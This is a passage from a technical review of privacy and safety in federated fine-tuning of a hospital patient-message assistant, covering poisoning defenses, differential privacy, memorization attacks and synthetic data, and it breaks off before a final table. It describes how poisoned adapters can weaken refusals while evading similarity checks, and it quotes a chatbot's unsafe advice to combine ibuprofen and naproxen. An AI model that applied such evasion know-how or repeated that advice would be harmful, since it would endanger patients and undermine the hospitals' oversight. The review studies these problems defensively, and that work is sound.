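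Some checks work while the updates stay hidden, but they don't test for unsafe behavior. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes ACORN, in which each client proves cryptographically that its hidden update stays within set limits, for example on its overall size. This stops a client from dominating the average with an enormous update, but an adapter trained on unsafe replies can be of normal size.

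In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the clients evaluate the combined model on their own data and report the loss to the server. The server uses these losses to update a reputation score for each client that took part in the previous round, without needing any client's individual update. But a model can become unsafe without getting worse at its ordinary work, as the stable helpfulness scores in the first experiment showed. In that case, the hospitals would report normal losses on their own messages.

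Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (*PRoVeFL*, 2026) go further and run Krum, the trimmed mean and other defenses on encrypted updates. Two or more servers share the work, and privacy holds as long as at least one is honest. To compare updates, the servers multiply them all by the same secret number and decrypt only the results. If the squared distances between updates are 4 and 9 and the secret number is 3, the servers see 36 and 81, which are both nine times the true values. The order is unchanged, so Krum selects the same update.

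Kasyap and colleagues tested this on small models with up to 818,000 weights, while the adapter in Tao and colleagues' experiments has 3.4 million. In an image-recognition task, accuracy dropped very little even when 40% of clients were malicious. That result may not carry over to the safety of language models, because Krum and the trimmed mean are among the defenses that failed in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Encryption lets a federation run these defenses privately, but it doesn't make them better at finding unsafe data.

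A more promising combination would be to run the classifier on encrypted updates. Its main step multiplies each number in the update by a fixed number and adds up the products. Kasyap and colleagues already do nearly the same calculation under encryption for FLTrust, a defense that compares each update with one the server trained on clean data. Nobody seems to have tried this with the classifier. A version for hospitals should decrypt only the total. In the existing design, the servers decrypt each product before adding them up, and because they know the numbers they multiplied by, they could apparently recover a hospital's whole update except for its scale.

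Outside overseers instead need to know whether the server screened the updates as claimed. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The server proves that it compared the updates by the published rule, excluded those below the threshold and averaged the rest correctly. At the scale tested, an auditor can check the proof within minutes without seeing any updates.

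The server still receives every update in readable form. Lesaignoux and colleagues did not try to hide updates from it because they considered that too much for one article. Defenses often sort and compare values, and when the data is hidden, the steps of the computation must not reveal which value was larger, so even simple comparisons take a lot of computation. The proof also hides which clients the server excluded and how many. An auditor would know that the server had followed its rule but not that it had rejected the farming hospital in every round. The rule is based on the similarity between updates, the same kind of measure that revealed no clusters in Ye and colleagues' test.

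### Screening the records at each hospital

Each hospital could instead screen its own records before training, since it is allowed to read them. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, tested this with 20 clients, starting from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave each client 1,000 examples, about 30% of them harmful, to simulate harmful data included by accident.

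Before the federated training, the model gave safe answers to 99.6% of harmful requests, by a test that looks for certain phrases. Afterward it was 72.5%. Noh and Baek tried two remedies, a filter at the clients and constitutional AI at the server:

| | Safe answers | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 99.6% | 6.8 |
| After federated training | 72.5% | 2.7 |
| With the filter | 81.2% | 2.4 |
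| With constitutional AI | 96.2% | 5.8 |
| With both | 96.3% | 6.1 |

The filter was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Without fine-tuning, it found only 0.5% of the harmful examples. After Noh and Baek fine-tuned it on 20,000 labeled examples from the same source, it found 73.7% of them, but only 56.7% of the examples it flagged were harmful. At these rates, if a client has 300 harmful and 700 acceptable examples, the filter removes about 221 harmful ones and 169 acceptable ones, which lowers the harmful share from 30% to about 13%. A hospital would need labeled examples from its own kind of messages to do even this well.

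Constitutional AI has the model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, then trains it to prefer the revised versions. Noh and Baek applied it to the combined model after every round, limiting it to 50 training steps to cut the time from 80 minutes to about three. It improved safety far more than the filter did and, like the repair that Ye and colleagues tested, does not require knowing where the harmful data came from.

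The server also controls constitutional AI and can show an overseer that it was part of the training. The filter, however, runs inside the hospital. A saboteur would not use it, and an honest hospital might turn it off because it removes so many good messages. The server could request a count of the records each hospital removed, but it could not verify the count.

### Would careless data be caught?

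The tests for sabotage would probably miss most careless data. In Noh and Baek's experiment, every client was equally careless, so no update would have stood out. The same could easily happen with hospitals. If clinicians at all three hospitals leave contingency plans out of their replies, their updates will be similar, and a hospital whose clinicians wrote good replies would be the most likely to look suspicious.

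The classifier might do a little better because it classifies each update separately, but Tao and colleagues tested it only with harmful clients that trained entirely on harmful data. A community hospital with 200 bad replies among 20,000 would send an update that mostly reflects ordinary messages.

Some careless data are easier to find at the hospital itself. Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, had each client score its records by how well the answer fits the question:

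$$\text{fit}(q, a) = L(a) - L(a \mid q)$$

$L(a)$ is the model's loss on the answer alone, and $L(a \mid q)$ is its loss when also given the question. If an export error attaches a reply about a refill to a message about a rash, the message hardly helps the model predict the reply, so the score is low. The client drops low-scoring records and trains on the highest-scoring ones first. On a set of medical research questions, accuracy was 75.0% with clean data, 68.1% when half the data were poor, and 75.1% after this screening. Scoring took about 1% as long as training.

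However, the method measures relevance, and Du and colleagues did not test safety. The assistant should not learn from a reply that grants the refill and ignores the numb arm, but such a reply fits the question well enough to get a good score.

Harmless records that weaken refusals are harder still to find. Like GradShield, the method of Wang and colleagues scores each record $z$ by the change it would make to the weights:

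$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\; \hat{V}_{\text{danger},m} - \hat{V}_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

$\Delta W_m(z)$ is the change that one training step on the record would make to weight matrix $m$. The two $\hat{V}$ terms are the directions in which that matrix moves when the model trains on harmful data and on safety data. A high score means the record pushes the model toward its harmful version.

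They ranked harmless instructions this way and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on groups of 1,000. Harmful requests succeeded 80% of the time after training on the riskiest group and 5% of the time after training on the least risky group. When they used Qwen3-8B to rank the instructions for Llama, the rates were 80% and 28%, so a ranking made with one model only partly carries over to another.

Wang and colleagues did not test this in a federation, but it could work in one. The server could compute the two directions from public data and send them to the hospitals. Each hospital could then score its own messages and leave out the riskiest. The server still could not confirm that a hospital had scored the same records it trained on.

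## What does differential privacy protect, and what does it cost?

Even if all three hospitals train on good records, their finished assistant may reveal what some patients wrote, and secure aggregation does not prevent that. Differential privacy (DP) puts a mathematical limit on what can leak by adding random noise during training, so that no single record changes the result much. This also limits how much the assistant can learn from each of the records a hospital most wants it to learn from, such as reports of near misses.

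### What clinical models remember

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outsider must know about a patient before a model reveals more. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients, without removing names, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. When the prompt gave only facts such as age and occupation, the model copied little and guessed diagnoses no better than chance. When the prompt gave the patient's name, date of birth and latest appointment, much of which an appointment reminder would show, 96% of the notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's real records.

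The notes also revealed diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they identified patients who had had an abortion with a score of 0.91 and patients with HIV with a score of 0.82. The scores were about 0.3 lower for similar patients whose records were not in the training data, so they mostly reflected memorization rather than inference. The copying figure somewhat overstates the harm, because 36% of the copied tokens were template text such as "Negative for chest pain". Ronaghi and colleagues also chose only patients with sensitive diagnoses and tested the model before any chatbot training.

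Ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same problem. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to diagnose patients. The model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information from those records, including 901 names. In a similar model, copying rose sharply by the third or fourth pass over the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A hospital that trained until accuracy peaked would therefore stop too late to avoid memorization.

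Other tests have found less leakage. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports no reliable reconstruction of individual patients from a model trained on health records, though the model weakly memorised random labels that the researchers had planted. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) found "limited but measurable" leakage from a model that answers questions about patients' records. The study tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. A basic version measures the model's loss on the record, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on it. Membership alone can be sensitive. If an assistant was trained only on an HIV clinic's messages, knowing that someone's message was among them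 reveals a diagnosis.

A failed attack shows only that this attack failed. DP limits what any attack could learn, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### The definition

Let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

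$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

For example, $S$ could be all the adapters that flag the message about the numb arm. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of getting one of these adapters by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus $\delta$. Epsilon is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

When $\delta$ is zero, the guarantee is called pure DP and directly limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks it 50% likely that a certain patient's message was in the training data. However much they study the adapter, they can become at most 52.5% sure if epsilon is 0.1, 73% sure if it is 1, and 99.9% sure if it is 7. An epsilon of 7 therefore guarantees very little protection by itself, although real attacks may learn much less than the limit allows.

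The $\delta$ term allows rare exceptions. A method that published each record in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition even with an epsilon of zero, so $\delta$ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

DP does not hide what a model learns from many people at once. If the assistant learns from hundreds of messages that orchard workers in the county often have a certain rash, a reader can infer that a particular orchard worker may have it, even if he never wrote to the hospital.

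### One step of private training

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In each training step, it computes separately how each record would change the weights, shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length, adds the changes together, and adds random noise to the sum. The shortening, called clipping, ensures that the noise is large enough to hide any one record.

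Suppose a model has only two weights, a batch has three messages, and the clipping length is 1:

| Message | Change it calls for | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill request | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Appointment question | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Pesticide exposure | (−3, 4) | 5 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (−2.1, 4.4) | | (0.3, 1.2) |

The training algorithm then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number. If the random draws are 0.4 and −0.9, the sum becomes (0.7, 0.3). Dividing by three gives the training step, (0.23, 0.10).

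Clipping removed four-fifths of the pesticide message's influence, and the first weight now moves in the opposite direction. Clipping usually affects surprising messages most, because they tend to produce the largest changes. Noise adds to the problem. It is no larger in a batch of 1,000 messages than in a batch of three, so a pattern stands out clearly when hundreds of messages share it but not when only one contains it.

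Every step uses some of the privacy budget, and a program called a privacy accountant tracks the total. Choosing batches at random makes each step use less, because each message is absent from most batches. This helps large hospitals more, since a batch of 100 is 0.1% of the teaching hospital's messages but 5% of the farming hospital's. The farming hospital would therefore need more noise for the same epsilon and number of steps.

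In a federation, each hospital can run DP-SGD on its own messages and send only the noisy updates. The privacy guarantee then covers those updates too, which limits attacks like the one Chen, Luo and colleagues used to reconstruct training text.

### Whose records does the budget cover?

The definition refers to "one record", and whoever sets up the training decides what counts as one. Most implementations protect a single training example. But the patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had 14 notes each on average, and a pupil could have 150 tutoring chats in a year. To see what a guarantee per example means for these people, remove their records one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, so removing $k$ records can change it by a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$. This is called group privacy. The largest possible factors under pure DP are:

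| Epsilon per record | One record | Three records | Twenty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 485 million |
| 3 | 20 | 8,103 | more than $10^{26}$ |
| 7 | 1,097 | 1.3 billion | more than $10^{60}$ |

An epsilon of 1, which would be strict for a patient with one note, therefore gives a patient with twenty notes almost no guarantee. If $\delta$ is not zero, it also grows, to as much as $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. With twenty notes, an epsilon of 1 and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, this exceeds 1, so the formula gives no guarantee.

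The remedy is to define a record as everything from one patient and to clip that patient's total contribution. Keeping the same epsilon then requires more noise or fewer training steps. Even then, a mother's message about her son counts as part of her record, so an institution may have to group records by family. The choice of unit matters more when staff copy notes from one visit to the next. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes.

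### A private medical chatbot

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applied DP to every stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for a medical chatbot. The project started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used conversations between patients and doctors from which software had already removed identifying details. Bhujel trained LoRA adapters with DP-SGD in the usual three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 174,957 examples, a reward model on 27,410 preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on 25,968 prompts.

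Bhujel made versions with stated total epsilons of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and compared them with models trained without DP. The safety rates come from 500 replies per model. The last row gives the most successful of six membership attacks, with 0.5 meaning a guess:

| | Base model | SFT without DP | RLHF without DP | PrivMedChat, epsilon 1 | PrivMedChat, epsilon 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the doctor's reply | 0.133 | 0.163 | 0.148 | 0.146 | 0.156 |
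| Research questions right when the answer is "yes" | 100% | 83% | 83% | 97% | 95% |
| Research questions right when the answer is "no" | 1% | 53% | 52% | 5% | 5% |
| Replies with hallucinations | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Replies with harmful advice | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Replies that escalate an emergency | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Best membership attack | 0.518 | 0.548 | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.545 |

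PrivMedChat's replies resembled the doctors' about as much as those of the models without DP. Three language models scored the version with epsilon 7 at 2.86 overall, compared with 2.48 for private SFT alone and 2.40 for SFT without DP. They did not score RLHF without DP, so the gain may come from RLHF, and how much the noise lowered the score remains unknown.

Differential privacy has a drawback on the research questions that the averages don't show. The base model answered "yes" to nearly all of them. Training without DP mostly corrected this, while private training barely did. Bhujel attributes the bias to the noise, but the base model already had it, so it seems more likely that the noise kept training from removing it. The correct answer is "no" for about a third of the questions, so the bias affects a fairly common case.

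The safety results are too coarse to support firm conclusions. Bhujel concludes that DP does not impair the recognition of urgent cases, but the difference between 5.0% and 4.4% is three replies, and the results don't show how many of the 500 messages called for escalation. The base model and RLHF without DP also both had lower hallucination rates than PrivMedChat.

The attacks also don't show that DP reduced leakage. They hardly worked on the models trained without DP, and their best result was against a model trained with it. Bhujel also planted 25 artificial strings in the training data and could not extract any of them from any model. The formal guarantee is what separates PrivMedChat from the others, so the privacy accounting behind it is important.

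Bhujel defines the total epsilon as the sum over the three stages, but the published settings give each stage the full amount. The version labeled 7 used an epsilon of 7 in every stage, which adds up to 21. A finer accounting method could bring the total below 21, but not down to the stated 7. The $\delta$ of one in 100,000 is also too large for 174,957 examples, because a method that published one or two whole conversations on average could satisfy it. The guarantee also covers each example separately rather than all the examples from one patient.

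The paper is also inconsistent about the prompts for the third stage, describing them in some places as public or synthetic, with no real patient information, and in others as coming from the same conversations as the rest of the training data. If they were public, the third stage would add no privacy loss and the sum would be 14.

A different weakness is that PrivMedChat's preference pairs reward specific answers over cautious ones, even when caution is right. In each pair, the doctor's real reply was treated as the better answer, and the worse one came from a language model told to play a non-expert, keep to high-level guidance and avoid detailed diagnosis. In one published example, similar to the message about the numb arm, a patient with a slipped disc reports new fever, numbness in one leg and extreme pain, a combination that needs urgent assessment. The base model begins by expressing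 sympathy and suggesting pain relief. PrivMedChat recommends ibuprofen and "also" naproxen, which patients shouldn't take together, along with muscle relaxants and a warm bath. It never tells the patient to seek care. The doctor's own reply missed the urgency too, so differential privacy worked as intended here while the chatbot learned a bad habit that many replies shared.

### Better optimizers and smaller secrets

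A hospital could avoid adding up the epsilons of the training stages by using different patients for each stage. Each patient's data would then go through only one stage, so the total epsilon would be the largest of the stages' epsilons. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes this split in its method. The drawback is that each stage has fewer records.

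The paper's main proposal is to replace DP-SGD with DP-AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. Noise makes those gradients look larger than they are, so DP-AdamW subtracts the expected effect of the noise. In a test of DPO on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average score from a separate reward model was 1.49 with DP-AdamW at an epsilon of 1 and 1.88 at an epsilon of 3, compared with 1.87 without privacy. With DP-SGD, it was 1.69 at an epsilon of 3.

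These scores suggest that privacy barely reduces performance at an epsilon of 3 or higher. Oddly, though, the model scored 1.60 with an epsilon of zero, which allows no learning from the data, and did worse with an epsilon of 1. Chen and colleagues also explain that their way of choosing batches rules out the usual privacy accountant, so they add up the privacy loss from each pass by a simpler rule. But they later write that they used the usual accountant. The advantage over DP-SGD is therefore more credible than any particular epsilon.

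*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with DP-SGD. At an epsilon of 16, the private model ranked 55% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO, and training took six times as long. Different settings may explain part of the conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. Jiang and colleagues used a learning rate a hundred times lower and batches a quarter of the size, and small batches make noise more harmful.

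Their own method, PrivDPO, hides only which of two answers somebody preferred. If a nurse changes her choice between two drafts, the DPO gradient changes along a single line that depends only on the text. It is therefore enough to add randomness along that line and leave the other directions alone. Let $\psi$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking, which determines how strongly DPO corrects it. PrivDPO replaces $\psi$ with

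$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon - 1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon + 1} \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon - 1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the start of training, $\psi$ is 0.5. With an epsilon of 1, the method pushes toward the nurse's choice with a strength of 1.08 in 73% of cases and toward the other draft with the same strength in 27%. The average push toward her choice is 0.5, the same as in ordinary DPO. Someone who saw one of these pushes could not be sure which draft she chose.

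At this epsilon, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained with PrivDPO ranked 63.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.8% for ordinary DPO. But the method assumes that the prompt and both answers are public, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it is not enough when they are sensitive. In a hospital, where the prompt is the patient's message, PrivDPO would hide the nurse's opinion of the drafts but would not protect the patient. It could suit hospitals that ask staff to judge replies to invented messages, because only the staff's preferences would need protection.

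### Near misses, poisoned records and small groups

Suppose a hospital finds three messages that staff marked routine shortly before the patients needed an ambulance. It adds corrected versions to the training data so that the assistant will flag such messages. If it trains under pure DP with an epsilon of 0.1, group privacy limits the combined effect of the three corrections to a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. If the assistant would have had a 10% chance of flagging the next such message without the corrections, it has at most a 13.5% chance with them. This limit follows from the definition of pure DP, so it applies to any training method that satisfies it.

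At an epsilon of 1 the factor is 20, so the definition would let the assistant learn the lesson almost completely. It doesn't guarantee this, because clipping and noise may still hide the effect of three messages among 122,000. The district has the same problem if only five pupils mentioned suicide in a year of chats.

Differential privacy limits only what a model learns from the protected records, so a hospital can use other material to teach the model about a danger that someone has already recognized. For example, a nurse can write 200 invented messages about numb arms, and the hospital can train on them without adding noise. The hospital could also give the model a written instruction. Neither method helps with a danger that appears in three records and that no one has noticed.

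The same limit protects against sabotage. At an epsilon of 0.1, someone who slips three poisoned records into the training data can raise the probability of any bad behavior by a factor of at most 1.35, for instance from 0.1% to 0.135%. This follows from the definition of differential privacy and doesn't require detecting the poisoned records. However, the noise in DP-SGD gives a guarantee with a small $\delta$ rather than pure DP, so a behavior that would otherwise never occur could become very slightly possible. The protection also weakens quickly as the number of bad records grows. With 200, the factor is $e^{20}$, which is no protection. The guarantee is therefore no help against a hospital whose whole dataset is bad, like the harmful clients in Ye and colleagues' federation.

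Differential privacy limits how much a group of patients can change the assistant, and this limit weakens as the group grows. At an epsilon of 0.1, twenty messages about pesticides can change the probability of a behavior by a factor of at most 7.4, while 200 can change it almost without limit. A community with few members in the data therefore gets an assistant that has learned less about it. PrivMedChat's trouble with "no" answers is consistent with this, but it involves types of question, not groups of people. There appears to be no published comparison of private and ordinary fine-tuning by patients' ethnicity or language for such an assistant, so a hospital would have to make its own.

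Leaving DP out can also be unfair. Ronaghi and colleagues point to evidence that software that removes identifying details works less well for some demographic groups, which leaves their members more exposed. DP gives every protected record the same guarantee, but the loss of accuracy differs between groups.

### Is a LoRA adapter private enough?

DP takes a lot of computation and memory, and some researchers think most institutions could do without it. Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, argue that LoRA alone protects sensitive data about as well as DP-SGD because a small adapter has little room to memorize details. They trained four models on simulated customer service chats and invented biographies, and measured privacy by how poorly each model predicted sensitive tokens in its training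 data, such as names and order numbers. LoRA did nearly as well as DP-SGD on this measure. It needed about two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning, while DP-SGD needed a third more computation than full fine-tuning and much more memory.

LoRA also did less damage to what the model already knew. After training on the customer service chats, Gemma-2B's accuracy on science questions fell by about 5% with LoRA and 70% with DP-SGD. Private training in a hospital could therefore harm the base model's other abilities or its safety. Changing all the weights may cause part of the damage, because full fine-tuning without noise was just as harmful. LoRA and DP-SGD can also be used together, as in PrivMedChat.

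*SOFT* (2025) supports the argument for LoRA. In its experiments, adapters leaked less than full fine-tuning when both models performed equally well, though finding the right settings took care. *JUMP* (2026) found that leakage grew with adapter size in language models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. The membership attack score rose from 0.512 with the smallest adapter to 0.675 with the largest, and reached 0.938 with full fine-tuning. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that looks for short stretches of text that a model predicts unusually well. Against a LoRA model, it identified 4.8% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. An older attack identified 1.8%, so testing with that one would have made the adapter look safer than it was.

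Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, provide the clearest counterexample. They trained a small LoRA adapter with DPO for only 100 steps, and a membership attack still scored 0.804. Attacks on Bhujel's LoRA models without DP scored close to 0.5. The difference probably has to do with their much smaller dataset and with the attack, which measures how far training has widened the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, the same gap that DPO trains the model to widen.

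Yang and colleagues then added examples that taught the model not to reveal invented secrets. The overall attack score fell to about 0.6, at least partly because the attack did poorly on the added examples. Even with the largest amount of these examples, the attack still scored 0.81 on both types of ordinary training pair, about the same as before. The lower overall score therefore doesn't show that the added examples can replace DP.

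LoRA reduces memorization in most of these tests, and a hospital that shares its adapter only with two partners under contract might reasonably rely on a small adapter that has withstood strong attacks. But Das and colleagues' measure is an average, so an adapter can score well on it while exposing a patient with an unusual message. A hospital that wants to publish its adapter needs a guarantee that covers that patient too, and only DP provides one.

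### What an overseer can prove and what it can no longer trace

DP lets an overseer check a privacy claim without reading any records. If the hospital discloses the unit of protection, the number of records, the batch size, the clipping length, the noise level and the number of training steps, anyone can recalculate epsilon. PrivMedChat's published settings were enough to reveal the mismatch in its privacy budget. The overseer still has to trust or confirm that the hospital trained with the settings it disclosed.

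The guarantee also holds whatever anyone does with the adapter afterward. DP-SGD's guarantee covers the intermediate versions of the model too, so a hospital could hand over all of them without any further loss of privacy. An overseer could then follow the training by testing each version, which hospitals might otherwise refuse to allow for fear of leaks. The training guarantee doesn't cover the results of tests on real patients' messages. For regulators in Europe, a small epsilon per patient would be good evidence that an adapter is anonymous, though the EDPB has not said how small it must be.

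In return, the overseer loses most of its ability to trace a behavior to particular records. Habits that thousands of replies share, like leaving out contingency plans, still show up in the model, and someone with access to the data could find their source. A mistake that comes from only a few records is much harder to trace. Suppose the assistant tells a patient with a numb arm to wait, and an investigator inside the hospital finds three training replies that gave the same bad advice. With an epsilon of 0.1, the assistant would have been at least 74% as likely to make this mistake if it had been trained without those replies. Retraining without them would add new random noise, so even if the mistake disappeared, the investigator could not tell whether the replies had caused it.

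## Can synthetic data replace the real records?

A hospital could use its real messages to produce artificial ones, then train the assistant only on the artificial ones. If it produces them under differential privacy (DP), it could generate as many as it liked, train several models on them and even publish the messages without using more of its privacy budget. An overseer could then read every example used in fine-tuning, which neither federated learning nor private training allows.

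The synthetic messages are useful only if they keep what made the real ones worth learning from. In published tests, they reproduce the style and most common patterns of clinical text better than its facts, and they tend to leave out rare cases.

### Three ways to make synthetic records

The most direct method is to fine-tune a language model on the real messages with DP-SGD and use it to generate new ones. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for making and checking synthetic text, puts a label called a control code in front of each training record. A hospital might use "refill request" or "new symptom" as labels. To get 500 synthetic messages about refills, it would prompt the trained model with "refill request" 500 times.

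Aug-PE needs no training. A public model proposes messages, and the hospital uses its real ones to choose among them. Software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Each real message counts as one vote for the proposal with the most similar embedding. The hospital adds noise to the vote totals, keeps the proposals with the most votes, asks the public model for variations on them, and repeats the process.

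Suppose that, of 1,000 votes from real messages, 620 go to a proposed refill request, 330 to an appointment question, 47 to a message about a rash and 3 to one about pesticides. Removing one patient's message lowers one total by one, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 can hide that change. The noise hardly affects the 620, but it could turn the 3 into −8 or 14.

Aug-PE works with commercial models whose weights the hospital can't see, but it can choose only from text the public model generates. According to *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026), this limits the method more than the noise does.

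*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes Term2Note, which builds long clinical notes from lists of medical terms. It splits each real note into up to six sections and finds each section's terms from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. It then trains a small language model with DP-SGD to write each section from its terms and the sections before it. To generate a note, Term2Note writes several versions and keeps the one that a medical language model rates most probable.

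A list of terms can identify a patient by itself. More than half of the real notes contained a term that appeared in no other note. An optional step therefore adds noise to each list's embedding and generates a new list from the noisy embedding.

Three physicians compared 412 pairs of notes, drawn from real notes and synthetic ones generated with an epsilon of 8. Notes from two versions of Term2Note won 52% and 54% of their comparisons, and notes from Aug-PE won 12%. If each kind of note appeared equally often, the real notes must have won about 82%. Two physicians then each checked a different set of 20 Term2Note samples for faults. One found no clinical problem in 45% of the samples. The other found more content errors, such as a note that described omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, as an antibiotic.

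Wu and colleagues also trained a program to assign diagnosis codes, which scored 0.57 out of 1 when trained on real notes and 0.52 when trained on Term2Note's at an epsilon of 8. The small gap is not strong evidence, because the program learned from only about 160 notes and did better at an epsilon of 5 than with no privacy protection. The privacy guarantee also applies to each note rather than each patient.

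### Making preference data

None of these methods produces preference pairs, which the hospitals would need for DPO. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, introduced one that does. DPPrefSyn learns what people preferred from private pairs and applies it to answers that contain no private data. For the message assistant, it would work like this:

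1. The hospital computes one embedding for the patient's message with the draft the nurse chose and another for the message with the draft she rejected. It subtracts them to get $d_i = \psi(x_i, a_i^+) - \psi(x_i, a_i^-)$, where $\psi$ is the embedding. This difference, typically about 1,000 numbers, represents what she liked about the chosen draft.
2. One DP method compresses each difference to 20 numbers, $z_i = P^\top d_i$. Another sorts the results into five clusters of similar preferences.
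3. For each cluster $k$, the hospital uses DP-SGD to train a reward model that consists of only 20 weights, $\theta_k$. Training minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(\langle\theta_k, z_i\rangle)$, which pushes the chosen drafts' scores above those of the rejected ones.
4. A public model writes five answers to each of many public prompts. For each prompt, the hospital picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and scores the answers with $\langle\theta_k, P^\top\psi(x,a)\rangle$. The highest and lowest become a new preference pair, unless their scores are too close.

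The clusters let the new pairs reflect disagreement. Suppose the compressed embedding had only two numbers, one for how clearly a draft says what to do if symptoms get worse and one for its length. A draft with a contingency plan is (1, 0.8), and a draft without one is (0, 0.3). A cluster with weights (2, −1) gives them scores of 1.2 and −0.3, so the draft with the plan ranks higher. A cluster with weights (0.5, −3) gives them scores of −1.9 and −0.9, so the shorter draft ranks higher. If 70% of the nurses' choices belong to the first cluster, its weights will determine the preferred draft in about 70% of the new pairs.

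Very little private information gets through this process. The nurses' choices affect the new pairs only through the compression, the cluster sizes and five lists of 20 weights. These can convey general preferences, but probably not a specific lesson, such as sending a patient with a numb arm to urgent care. In a membership attack on a Qwen model trained with DPPrefSyn's data, the attacker scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. The attacker scored 0.70 when the model was trained on the real pairs, even with an epsilon of 4.

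The formal guarantee has two weak points. Gao and Yang set $\delta$ to one divided by the number of records, which is too large. Their privacy analysis also doesn't seem to account for the exact cluster sizes, which the algorithm uses to pick clusters. Adding noise to those five counts would be a simple fix.

### How much of the gain comes from the model that wrote the answers?

For their main result, Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model, on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4o then compared the model's answers with the ones people had preferred. With an epsilon of 2, the model won 56.5% of the comparisons after training on DPPrefSyn's synthetic data and 37.0% after training on the real pairs.

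Privacy noise explains little of that gap, because the model's win rate was only 38.7% after training on the real pairs without privacy. The gap more likely arises because a finished chat model from the Llama family wrote the synthetic answers. Before DPO, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers already gave win rates of 55.2% with synthetic data and 31.5% with real data. DPO then added 1.3 points with the synthetic pairs and 5.5 with the real ones. The private preferences also affect supervised fine-tuning somewhat, since the reward models determine which answers Pythia imitates.

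Gao and Yang tested the writer's contribution on OpenAssistant, another public dataset, with an epsilon of 4:

| Training data | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Real prompts and real answers | 6.1% |
| Answers from the same writer as DPPrefSyn's, ranked by a reward model | 9.5% |
| DPPrefSyn with OpenAssistant's prompts | 10.4% |
| DPPrefSyn with 52,000 public prompts | 11.9% |

Better answers alone account for more than half of the total gain. With OpenAssistant's prompts, DPPrefSyn leads the second row by 0.9 points, about as much as its results varied from run to run. The rest of the gain came with the larger set of public prompts. Gao and Yang conclude that the method's advantage does not come simply from using a stronger model to write the answers. That is fair, but the model that writes the answers seems to matter more than anything else they tested.

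Changing the writer confirms this. The table shows the share of comparisons that three other models won, again with an epsilon of 4:

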